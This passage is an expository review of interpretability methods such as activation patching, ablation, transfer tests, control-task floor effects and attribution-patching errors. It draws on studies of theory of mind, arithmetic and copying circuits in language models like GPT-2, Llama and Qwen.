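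Using more stories probably made the selection more reliable. Tsvilodub and colleagues repeatedly selected units on 90% of their stories and checked them on the other 10%. The main contrast in activity, between beliefs and photographs, reappeared in at least eight of ten repetitions. They also recorded activity at the last token before the answer, while AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged over the whole text. Averaging gives more weight to the stories' vocabulary, so it may favour units that respond to words about people.

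However, Tsvilodub and colleagues selected units by the size of the difference in activity between the two kinds of story, regardless of its direction. Their "theory of mind" units could therefore include some that were *more* active on photograph stories. This method is better at finding units that respond differently to the two kinds of story, but worse at finding units that are more active on false-belief stories. No study varied these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

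Another problem with the localiser is that subtracting activity on photograph stories removes whatever the two tasks have in common. If a model uses the same units to recall what Tom believes and what a schedule shows, those units may be equally active in both tasks, and the localiser will leave them out. That would explain the null result that Jamaa and colleagues found, but so would ten stories being too few to identify specialised units.

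Selecting units by their effects instead of their activity avoids this problem. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which compared 46 tasks. Ablating the neurons selected for social tasks lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and 2.0% elsewhere. Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise recommend activation patching to get a more precise account.

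### Patching stories about beliefs

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used patching to trace how models answer questions about what characters believe. They studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model answered correctly.

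In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, and Carla then fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes her container holds, and it should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes Bob's container holds.

The most informative experiment used a donor story in which Carla came first and filled her container with tea. When Prakash and colleagues patched the residual stream after layer 56 at the last position of the prompt, the model gave the donor's answer, "tea", in all 80 cases. The patched activation therefore already contained the word.

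When they patched layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was neither the donor's answer nor the receiving run's and did not appear in the donor story. The patch must have carried over the information that the answer was the *first* drink, and the model then looked up that drink in the receiving story. Like the multiple-choice test that Mueller and colleagues used, this experiment distinguishes an activation that encodes a position from one that encodes a word, so it is strong evidence about what the activation represents.

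Prakash and colleagues call the process a *lookback*, because attention heads go back to an earlier position to collect information when it becomes relevant. Their proposed account has four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at the names of the characters and containers record whether each came first or second.
2. The model copies this information to the drink that belongs with them, where it is present in layers 33 to 38.
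3. When a question names a character and a container, the model copies their order to the last position. Attention heads find the drink stored with the matching order and retrieve whether that drink came first or second.
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this result to retrieve the drink itself.

Other patches support the earlier steps. For example, exchanging the activations at the two drinks, using a donor story with the sentences in the opposite order, made the model answer with the other drink. The effect was strongest in layers 33 to 38. Prakash and colleagues also searched for smaller parts of the activations that carried this information. The misleading directions in GPT-2 show that such a search can succeed even in parts of the model that it doesn't normally use for the task. But in the beer and tea experiment, patching the whole residual stream gave the same result, so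 the conclusion doesn't depend on the search.

Another set of stories stated whether one character could see the other's actions. Changing this from "cannot" to "can" should change some answers from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching the sentence about visibility produced this change in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer positions produced it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. One would expect this pattern if the model had to match information at one position with information at the other. Prakash and colleagues are less certain about what the model retrieves in this step.

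These experiments are good evidence that the models use a systematic procedure, but they don't show that it is specific to beliefs. In the basic stories, each container is filled only once, so a character is either right about its contents or has no information. The model can answer by finding who filled which container. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, a dataset that does include false beliefs, but BigToM is still a social task. They also connect the lookback to earlier work on entity tracking and argue that it has a basic role in reasoning about information in a prompt, which makes a shared mechanism more plausible than one used only for reasoning about minds.

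### Extending the test to photographs

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis (Sahin, 2026), already provides some evidence from photograph stories. It studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with matched prompts that varied a character's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked whether an initial representation differed from the present facts. These heads affected the answer both when the representation was a belief and when it was a photograph. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer.

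Sahin concludes that the model may solve false-belief problems with a general mechanism for detecting when a representation differs from reality. The result is more direct evidence of a shared mechanism than the localiser studies provide, because it concerns the causal role of the same heads on both tasks. However, it comes from a single model, and the heads may affect one task more than the other.

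No published study appears to have repeated the lookback experiments with photographs, so the test described here is a proposal. The prompt describes one photograph of a bottle of beer and another of a cup of coffee, and the model must answer what the second photograph shows in the cup. The donor prompt reverses the order of the photographs and replaces the drinks, as in the stories about Bob and Carla. In both the belief and photograph versions, someone should later change the contents of the containers, so that the model has to set aside the present facts. The prompts should also match in length.

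| Patch | If beliefs have a dedicated mechanism | If retrieval is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that retrieve the answer in belief stories | Large effect on belief stories, little on photograph stories | Similar effects on both |
| Whole residual stream at the last position, in late layers | Large effect on both | Large effect on both |
| Order information from a photograph story, copied into a belief story | No consistent change to the other drink | Answer changes to the other drink in the belief story |

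Repeating the late-layer patch would provide almost no evidence about whether the mechanism is dedicated, because the activation there already contains the answer, regardless of how the model computed it. Similar effects in earlier layers could still come from different heads that write to the same place, so the researcher would need to compare individual heads or small groups of them.

Copying order information between tasks would be a more specific test. Suppose the donor's answer is the first photograph's drink, while the receiving story's answer is Carla's coffee, which came second. If the patched model answers "beer", the model must represent order in both tasks in a form that its later layers can use in the same way. It might still use different heads in each task to produce that information. If the patch fails, the model may represent order differently in the two tasks, but that alone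 would not show that it has a mechanism dedicated to minds.

An effect on belief stories alone would be surprising given the evidence from entity tracking and Sahin's experiments. Before interpreting it, a researcher would have to check, as usual, how difficult the control task is and how large the gap is between its unpatched runs. An equal effect on both tasks would suggest that they share the step of retrieving the answer, but the model might still have a dedicated mechanism for determining what a character knows.

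The stories about visibility are best suited to testing that possibility. A control could replace the two people with two cameras, one of which can record the other's surroundings. The model would still have to combine information about what each camera can record with information about the drinks, but no one in the story would see or believe anything. If patching the same heads changed "unknown" to the name of a drink only when the story was about people, that would be evidence that the model has a step specific to what people know.

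## Moving an operation between problems of the same structure

Copying order information from a photograph story into a belief story, as proposed, would be a *transfer test*. Unlike in a control task, both problems require the function under study, and the researcher checks whether an activation from one changes how the model solves the other. If it does, the activation may represent an operation that applies to both problems, not just the words or numbers in one of them.

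### An example with numbers and directions

The numbers 0 to 3, arranged in a circle so that 0 comes after 3, can be matched in that order with north, east, south and west. Moving to the next number then corresponds to turning right, and moving to the previous one to turning left. The two systems are *isomorphic*, which means that translating and operating give the same result in either order. For example, the number after 1 is 2, which translates to south. Translating 1 first gives east, and a right turn from east also gives south.

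Suppose the donor prompt asks which number comes after 1, and the receiving prompt asks which way a person faces after turning left from south. Without a patch, the answers are 2 and east. The answer to the receiving prompt after the patch suggests what the patch transferred.

| Answer after the patch | What the patch probably carried |
|---|---|
| West | The operation, since a right turn from south leads to west |
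| South | The donor's answer, translated into a direction |
| 2 | The donor's answer or its whole context |
| East | Nothing that changed the answer |

The two starting points should not correspond. If the person had started facing east, which corresponds to 1, the operation and the translated answer would both have led to south.

### A pre-specified test with numbers and letters

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, ran a test of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study used three systems with 16 members each: the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The operations were successor and predecessor, which wrap around at the ends, and reflection, which swaps the first member with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on.

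Shan did not copy whole activations between problems. In one case, the steps were:

1. Ask for the successor of 3 and for its predecessor, and subtract the first activation from the second.
2. Ask for the successor of the letter i, which is j.
3. Add the difference from step 1 to the activation at the same layer, and measure how far the model's preference moves from j towards h, the predecessor of i.

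The subtraction removes much of what the two number prompts have in common, including the number 3. The starting points do not correspond, because 3 matches the letter d and Shan shifted every starting point by five places.

The 36 candidates for transfer were all the combinations of two prompt wordings, three pairs of systems and six ordered changes of operation. Shan fixed this list, the controls and the criteria for passing in advance, but in a private record rather than a public registry. Shan chose the layers using one set of data, the construction set, and kept the confirmation set sealed until that choice was final. Because a few of the 36 candidates could succeed by chance, Shan also corrected the p-values for the number of candidates.

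In the construction data, 12 candidates met the requirements for the model's unpatched answers, and five of them passed the causal test. In the confirmation data, six met the requirements and three passed. Only one candidate passed in both datasets: the change from successor to predecessor between integers and letters, with a prompt that spelled out the whole procedure (corrected p = 0.007). Most of the others were not causally tested in the confirmation data, so their failure to pass is not evidence that the operation would not transfer.

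For the successful candidate, Shan compared the real difference with three kinds of control.

| What Shan added or replaced | Average patching effect | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The real difference | 0.55 | |
| 32 random directions of equal size | 0.03 | Any change this large would shift the answer |
| The difference for another change of operation | 0.29 | Any change of operation would have the same effect |
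| Four patches that should do nothing | 0 | The patching software alters the output |

The last row includes adding zero and replacing an activation with itself. All 1,344 of these trials had an effect of exactly zero. The random directions also had little effect, but they are easy to outperform because the model is probably insensitive to most random changes.

The strictest comparison is what Shan calls the shuffled control, which uses the difference for another change of operation. It closed about half as much of the gap as the real difference, possibly because a patch can raise the score just by making j less likely. The control would do this if it also moved the model away from the successor, for example towards reflection. The part of the effect that is specific to the requested change is therefore about 0.27 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.34). It was 0.37 in one direction between the two systems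 and only 0.16 in the other.

These controls don't rule out a simpler explanation. The predecessor of any number lies two places before its successor, so the difference that Shan added might represent "two places back" rather than "predecessor". Adding it to an activation that already favours j would produce h. Shan used layers 20 and 21 because strong transfer of answers began only at layer 22, which makes this explanation less likely, but weaker transfer could have begun earlier.

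Reflection would be a better test, because its distance from the successor depends on the starting point. From 3, the reflection (12) lies eight places after the successor (4), but from i, the reflection (h) lies two places before the successor (j). A patch that carried only a distance would move the answer eight places forward from j, to b. Three changes involving reflection passed in the construction data and one in the confirmation data, but none passed in both.

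Shan also repeated the successful test with a second software library and got the same estimates, which makes a software error unlikely but adds no new data. Shan emphasises that the result concerns one model, one wording and one pair of layers. It is moderate evidence that something about the change from successor to predecessor transfers from numbers to letters, but weak evidence that the model has a general representation of these operations.

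### When a patch carries the answer

Quirke studied the attention head for clock times as part of a wider study of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using problems about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times. The study's title names four properties that researchers might treat as evidence of a head's role. A head is *necessary* if removing it damages performance, and *decodable* if a classifier can read the task from its activation. It is *reversible* if restoring its own activation repairs the damage. It is *transferable* if patching its activation from a donor prompt into another prompt makes the model perform the donor's operation there.

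Transfer of an operation is hard to establish when the donor and receiving problems use the same numbers. Suppose a researcher patches from 8 + 2 into 8 − 2, and "10" becomes more likely. The patch may have carried addition, which the model then applied to 8 and 2, or it may have carried the answer 10. Quirke's controls test for these and other explanations. The problems in the table are made up to show how the controls work.

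| Control | What replaces the activation from 8 + 2 | Explanation if "10" rises as much |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | Activation from 9 − 3 | The patch carries general context from another prompt |
| Same answer | Activation from 5 × 2 | The patch carries the answer |
| Same prompt | Activation from 8 − 2 itself | The patching procedure disturbs the model |
| Matched random | Random change of the same size | Any change this large has the effect |

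A result counts as transfer only if the real donor outperforms the controls and changes which answer the model ranks first. The clock-time head failed the same-computation control.

The activation of a head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct distinguished relations such as "largest" and "smallest". Quirke found a small set of directions in this activation that responded to such relations among numbers, letters, dates and times. Adding an amplified signal from these directions raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222. In the same-answer control, however, donors with the same answer but a different task could raise it by a similar amount. The patch also never changed the top answer in a set of ten closely balanced problems. The shift is therefore weak evidence that the patch carried the relation.

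A head can also matter because it helps the model produce an answer it has already selected. In Qwen's arithmetic problems, restoring the most important head at the answer positions repaired all the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the problem positions repaired only 2%. Such a head probably isn't where the model chooses between addition and subtraction.

None of the tested heads transferred an operation cleanly, including the more promising ones. For two heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, restoring activations while the model read a comparison problem repaired about 95% and 104% of the damage. But when Quirke moved their activations between problems that asked for opposite relations, the log-probability of the donor's answer fell by 0.21 and 0.02. For a head that mattered for dates in Mistral-7B-Instruct, restoration repaired all the damage, but transfer changed the log-probability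 by only 0.001. Quirke ran the full set of controls on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

Quirke ran two positive controls to test whether the method could detect any transferable operation. One used a *function vector*, an average activation that represents a task the model has learned from examples. Adding a function vector for comparisons raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite relation.

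The other positive control used small transformers trained to add and subtract modulo 10. In one of three training runs, the model developed a compact representation of the operation. Changing this representation raised the rate at which the model switched operations from 0.04 to 0.94, while the strongest random change produced a rate of 0.33.

The method can therefore detect some transferable states, but neither control shows that it could detect one in the attention heads of a large model whose prompt already specifies another operation. Quirke is right not to conclude that no such state exists. The result does show that the first three properties together are not enough to infer the fourth.

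Shan's result does not contradict this, although both studies used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shan changed the residual stream, while Quirke mostly tested individual heads. Shan's criterion for success was also weaker, because the model's preference had to shift but its answer did not have to change. If the model was about equally confident in its two unpatched answers, an average effect of 0.55 would have left j and h almost equally likely.

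### Rules learned from examples

Transfer was stronger in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, in which Melissa Wessel gave three models rows of arbitrary words. Depending on the rule, the third word in each row repeats either the first ("river chair river") or the second ("river chair chair"). The last row stops after two words, and the model must supply the third. Both rules work with any words, so two prompts can have the same structure but no words in common.

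Earlier work had divided the heads involved into three groups. Abstraction heads convert words into roles, such as "first word in the row". Induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads find the word that has that role. Wessel copied activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts that contained only the unfinished row.

In Gemma 2 2B, patching 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, out of 208 in total, raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on the first rule and from 8% to 73% on the second. Patching random heads outside the circuit left accuracy at about 1% on the first rule and 9% on the second. A general disturbance would not explain the gain, because it depends on which heads receive the donor's activations.

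These donors ended in the same two words as the receiving prompt, so their activations could have contained the answer. Patching the retrieval heads alone gave 18% on the first rule, which Wessel takes as evidence against simple copying. On the second rule it gave 43%, which is weaker evidence against copying.

Wessel therefore also used donors with the same rule but entirely different words, and patched only the induction heads. The table gives accuracy on prompts without examples.

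| Model and repeated word | No patch | Donor with the same words | Donor with different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, first | 1.0% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, second | 7.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, first | 2.5% | 35.5% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, second | 1.0% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B, first | 0.0% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B, second | 2.5% | 51.5% | 26.5% |

In Llama, changing the donor's words made almost no difference, so what these heads transferred did not depend on particular words. In Gemma and Qwen, part of the effect did depend on the donor's words. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses donors from different questions for the same reason, to separate reusable support for reasoning from the numbers and names in one problem.

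Even the Llama figures could reflect something less specific than a rule. If a patch made the model repeat one of the two words at random, accuracy would also rise by similar amounts on both rules. To exclude this, a researcher would have to patch from donors with both different words and opposite rules, and count how often the model gives each word.

A further experiment provides the missing evidence for Gemma. Wessel made a function vector for each rule by averaging over many prompts, so that no particular word could determine the result. Adding these vectors to new prompts without examples gave 86% accuracy on the first rule and 89% on the second, while random vectors of the same size gave at most 0.5%. If both function vectors had merely encouraged repetition, their accuracies could not have added up to more than 100%, so they must have carried information about which word to repeat.

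This success required multiplying the vectors by 25. At its original strength, the vector for the first rule raised accuracy only from 1% to 2%. The experiment shows that the vector contains the rule and that the model can act on it, but not that the model normally uses a signal of this form and strength. The vectors do seem to act through the known circuit, since ablating the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 13% and 29%.

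The circuit is not specific to these two rules. Gemma's leading induction and retrieval heads were also the most important heads in letter problems, where the model had to learn to replace a letter with its successor or predecessor. But Wessel did not repeat the transfer experiments on those problems. The method for choosing heads compares prompts with different rules, so it can miss components that both rules need.

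### Shared operations and incompatible encodings

A patch that works across two kinds of problem is evidence against a mechanism dedicated to either kind. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The researchers patched activations from the middle of the model on "6+8=" into questions about months, and the model answered "February" about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. Patching from a question about months into an addition problem produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The patches used directions learned with DAS separately on each task, so the training could not have created the link between the tasks.

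Feucht and colleagues also identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that mattered for ordinary addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. All but one of the neurons they selected for questions about months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. A researcher who had studied only months might have concluded that the neurons were specialised for the calendar.

The patch carried the sum, but because every problem required addition, it could not reveal where the model represented the operation. When activations came from questions about months that the model got wrong, patching them into an addition problem still gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. Successful transfer can therefore show that two tasks share an intermediate result without showing how the model chooses or performs the operation.

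Failed transfer is harder to interpret, because a model may represent the same thing differently in two kinds of problem. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer an interval and apply it again. In one prompt, a conference lasted from January 13 to March 13, and the model had to give the end date of an equally long period starting on May 13. The answer depends on the three months named in the prompt, which the researchers varied independently.

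They averaged activations over these variations to separate the part that depends jointly on the first two months from the part that depends on all three. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the first part encoded the interval. Replacing it with the corresponding part from a prompt about hours preserved most of the model's accuracy on months. Combining the two domains could also change the interval and shift the answer to match.

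In later layers, the part that depends on all three months encoded the answer. Moving this part between domains worked for some combinations of model and domain but not others. It worked once Arora, Liu and colleagues aligned the directions the two domains used. Without the alignment, someone could have mistaken a difference in encoding for a lack of shared structure.

As with learned directions, a sufficiently flexible alignment might create the correspondence it is meant to reveal. To check, researchers could fit a second alignment to a scrambled correspondence, for example by matching January with seven o'clock and February with two o'clock. If the second alignment worked equally well, successful transfer would be weak evidence of how the model relates the two domains.

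Many results will fall between full transfer and none. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports them on a scale set by two reference points:

transfer index = (transfer between types − random transfer) / (transfer within a type − random transfer)

An index of 0 means the patch does no better than a random one, and 1 means it works as well between types of problem as within one type. The study set 0.7 in advance as the minimum for a shared mechanism, and it describes lower values as partial transfer if they are well above random. If the random heads are used as the zero point, the induction heads in the table above would score about 0.74 for Gemma's first rule and 0.48 for Qwen's second.

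The index is informative only if transfer within a type clearly outperforms the random patch. In Qwen, even donors with the same words raised accuracy on the first rule to only 6.5%, so the failure of donors with different words is weak evidence about whether the model represents that rule independently of the words.

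## Copying and arithmetic: when the control task cannot register an effect

In Wessel's experiment, Qwen solved so few problems on the first rule, even with a well-matched donor, that it could hardly have done worse with a less suitable one. Control tasks can fail in the same way. If a model can barely do the control task, no intervention will make its performance much worse, and any site that matters for the target task will seem specific to that task. This happened in Huang's study of copying in GPT-2 small, which used addition as the control, even though Huang was careful about almost everything else.

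Huang used ablation rather than patching. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head contributes, so the result doesn't show which information mattered, and the size of the effect can't be compared with that of a patching effect. Several of the study's lessons apply equally to patching. Researchers should test the selected sites on new examples, compare them with other sites, check that the software changes the right numbers, and choose a control task on which the output measure can change.

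### Five heads selected for copying

Huang ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the right word fell. Huang used half of the 200 copying problems to select the five heads with the largest effects, and the other half to test them. Without this split, luck would have inflated the five heads' measured effects, because the largest of 144 noisy measurements are usually too large. Luck mattered little here, since the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974.

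The effects are in *nats*, the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms. Losing one nat divides a probability by about 2.72. Losing 0.412 nats, the average for the five heads, multiplies it by 0.66, so a probability of 60% would fall to about 40%. Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller, 72-head relative of GPT-2.

| Average effect of ablating one head, in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
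|---|---|---|
| Selected heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads, copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Random heads, copying minus addition | 0.011 | 0.023 |

The selected heads clearly matter for copying. In both models, at most one of 1,000 random sets of either kind had as large an effect (p = 0.001). The evidence that they matter *more* for copying than for addition is much weaker in GPT-2 small (p = 0.078), but it looks strong in DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001).

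If the figures come from the same examples, subtracting them shows that ablating a selected head lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27 nats in GPT-2 small and 0.09 in DistilGPT2, which may explain why the models differ. But DistilGPT2 got none of its 200 addition problems right, and GPT-2 small also scored at the bottom of the scale, so the gap does not establish that the copying heads are shared with addition in GPT-2 small and dedicated to copying in DistilGPT2.

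### Floors and ceilings

A *floor effect* occurs when performance is so low that it can't fall much further. Suppose a model gets 90% of copying problems and 5% of addition problems right, and ablating a head eliminates half of its right answers on each task. Accuracy falls by 45 points on copying and 2.5 on addition. The head is equally important to both tasks, but the comparison makes it look specific to copying. Addition accuracy could fall by at most 5 points even if the whole model were destroyed, so a small drop there can't show whether the head is specific to copying.

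A *ceiling effect* occurs at the other end of the scale. If the right answer is 5 logits ahead of the next-highest answer, an intervention can reduce that lead by 3 without changing any answers. The same intervention would change every answer on a task where the lead was 2. A ceiling on the control task can therefore also make a shared site look specific to the target task. A floor or ceiling on the target task can hide a site that is specific to it.

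Huang recommends log-probability because it can register changes that accuracy misses. It has no hard floor, since a probability of 0.1% can still fall to 0.01%. However, a more sensitive measure doesn't make the model able to do the control task. DistilGPT2's average log-probability for the right sum was −7.38 nats, or a probability of about 0.06%, compared with 38% for the right word in copying. When a model isn't adding, the log-probability of the right sum probably reflects little more than the probability the model gives to numbers of that kind. The DistilGPT2 result is therefore good evidence that the heads matter more for copying than for this general tendency, but weak evidence that they would matter more for copying than for another task the model can do.

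For the same reason, the small difference in GPT-2 small does not show that copying and addition share a mechanism. The heads may simply make numbers more likely when the prompt contains numbers. A better control would be a task the model performs about as well as it performs copying.

Restoring patches avoid the usual floor because they are meant to improve performance in the receiving run. But if the model also fails in the donor run, the patch has nothing to restore, and the gap between the two runs will be close to zero. The patching effect is the change in performance divided by this gap, so it becomes erratic when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.04, a chance change of 0.02 gives an effect of 0.5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, therefore treats the ratio as interpretable only when the gap is positive and not too small.

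As a safeguard, *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which patched information about the expertise of a model's conversation partner, excludes every combination of layer and conversational turn where the gap is below 0.05. This removes 20.1% of the combinations. Anyone comparing two tasks this way should report how many cases they exclude from each, because the remaining cases may no longer be comparable if most of the exclusions are on the control task.

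### Changing the wrong numbers

Huang also found that a natural way to program the ablation gives almost meaningless results. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768, then multiplies the list by a matrix to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Each block of 64 in the original list belongs to one head, but the multiplication mixes all 12 heads into every number of the result.

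Setting a block to zero after the multiplication therefore removes part of every head's contribution but leaves most of the intended head's. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, and again the top fives did not overlap.

The same mistake can occur in patching, because copying a block after the multiplication transfers a slice of the combined output of all the heads. Replacing all 12 blocks together gives essentially the same result before or after the multiplication, so a test on the whole layer could pass even if every result for a single head was wrong. A control task would not reveal the error either, because patching would change the same wrong numbers on both tasks.

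Results that look implausible sometimes expose a faulty patch, but a valid patch can also produce them. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching StableLM-2 1.6B gave effects of about 1 at every layer, including the earliest, and 1.38 on control prompts. The paper concludes that the patch was invalid, partly on the grounds that an effect cannot exceed 1. In fact it can, because a patch can push the output beyond the donor's. Full recovery at an early layer is also expected if the patch covers every position where the prompts differ. The results were a good reason to inspect the code, but they did not prove that it was faulty.

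### From correlation to mechanistic role

Huang arranges the claims that researchers make about a component on a ladder that runs from correlation to mechanistic role. Applied to the copying heads, the evidence looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ablating the heads affects copying | Strong, since the effect appears on new examples |
| They matter more than comparable heads | Strong in both models |
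| They matter more for copying than for other tasks | Weak in GPT-2 small; in DistilGPT2, a clear difference from a poor control |
| They perform a particular step of copying | Ablation alone cannot show this |

The study supports a causal effect on copying that exceeds the effects of matched heads. Huang says that the evidence for specificity in GPT-2 small is not robust, and sensibly does not treat the results from the two models as evidence of a universal copying circuit. A claim that a function has been *located* usually belongs in the last two rows of the table, and strong evidence for the first two can easily make the claim seem better supported than it is.

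### When a site's effect depends on other sites

A control task that the model performs well avoids a floor effect, but the measured effect of a single site can still mislead, partly because backup components may compensate for a change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that one layer can also compensate for another, even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have made it robust to damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effects of single heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of ordinary text and found that the model partly compensated for changes to many heads in later layers.

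When a head is disrupted, other heads may compensate more on one task than on another. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit on both the target task and the control task. If other heads replace 0.7 of that on the target task and 0.2 on the control, disrupting the head lowers the logit by 0.3 on the target task and 0.8 on the control. The head would seem to matter more for the control task, although it contributes equally to both.

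Compensation is one kind of *interaction*, where a site's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure interaction by comparing restoring and disrupting patches. The table below gives made-up logit differences for one head on two tasks. "Clean" means taken from the run that shows the behaviour, and everything else comes from the other run.

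| What comes from the clean run | Target task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The head only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Everything except the head | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Everything | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Restoring the head gains 1.0 on both tasks. Disrupting it costs only 0.1 on the target task (1.2 − 1.1) but 1.0 on the control (1.2 − 0.2). A researcher who used restoring patches would call the head shared, while one who used disrupting patches would call it specific to the control task. The interaction is the difference between the two measurements:

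interaction = disrupting effect − restoring effect

It is −0.9 on the target task, where the rest of the model can nearly replace the head, and 0 on the control task, where the contributions are additive.

Real interactions can be this large. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers from the sentences about John and Mary. Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head, but disrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294, the twelfth largest.

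Other heads show the opposite pattern. Nine heads that help the model detect a repeated name all rank among the top 26 when disrupted, but only one does when restored. Their output is useful only if later heads are also processing a prompt with a repeated name, so restoring one alone has almost no effect. So neither kind of patch is correct in general.

### How the prompt pairs affect interactions

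Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the size of an interaction has an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ (change at the site) × (change in the rest) × (greatest curvature)

The first factor is how much the site's output differs between the two runs, and the second is how much the signal that bypasses the site differs. The third, curvature, measures how far the later computation departs from simple addition, where each change has the same effect regardless of other changes. If any of the three is zero, the interaction is also zero.

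Prompt pairs that differ more can therefore produce larger interactions. On the sentences about John and Mary, restoring and disrupting patches ranked the heads of GPT-2 small similarly when the donor prompt swapped the two names (a rank correlation of 0.919). When the donor used three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509. The task and model were the same, so the choice of donor alone changed which heads seemed important. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with the unrelated names was 0.15.

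If the prompts in each target pair differ by one word and those in each control pair differ by several, a head might seem specific only because its interactions are larger on one task. The two tasks should therefore use pairs that differ by similar amounts, as well as prompts with similar structures. But making the prompts within each pair as similar as possible can hide relevant heads. The donor prompt with swapped names also contains a repeated name, so with disrupting patches, none of the four heads in one group that helps to detect repetition would rank in the top 26.

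Interactions between groups of heads also complicate comparisons that change many sites at once. Vaidvanathan and colleagues disrupted the 26 heads in the published circuit, using donors with unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they disrupted all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Disrupting only the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, so those heads help when the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong name once it is disrupted. A comparison set could likewise help on one task and do harm on another because of what the rest of the model is doing.

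Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should study interactions instead of trying to eliminate them, because guaranteeing that none remain would require a search over combinations of components, and large models have far too many to search. A comparison between two tasks can follow a modest version of this advice by using both restoring and disrupting patches on each task. If both kinds of patch show the same difference between the tasks, the result is less likely to depend on an interaction with the rest of the model. If they disagree, describing the site as "specific" is too simple.

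### Errors in fast estimates of patching effects

Researchers often do not measure patching effects at all, because each site needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens would give the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion neuron sites. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects at all sites from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to a tiny change at each site. The estimate assumes that this sensitivity stays constant:

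estimated effect = sensitivity × (donor activation − receiving activation)

Attribution patching fails when the sensitivity changes between the original and patched values. Suppose a head gives an earlier word almost all its attention, with a weight of 0.998. The weight is *saturated*, meaning that small changes in the score that determines it have almost no effect. If a patch lowers the score from 6 to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, but attribution patching would predict a fall of only 0.02 because it uses the sensitivity at the original score. If the head is saturated on the target task but not on the control, the estimates could hide its importance for the target and make it look specific to the control.

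Cancellation can also hide an effect. Suppose a site raises the right answer's score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later components, so its true effect is 0.10. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the estimated effect is only 0.01. The same error would hardly matter on a task where the two parts did not nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues modified attribution patching to reduce both problems.

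Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear computation after the patched site rather than to the site itself. A neuron's local response is therefore a poor indicator of the error. In the three model families they examined, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). The table shows how much the errors vary between tasks. Each figure is the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

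| Model | Facts | Sentences about John and Mary | Choosing a later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not reported | 18% | 44% |
| Pythia-410M | 69% | 22% | 36% |
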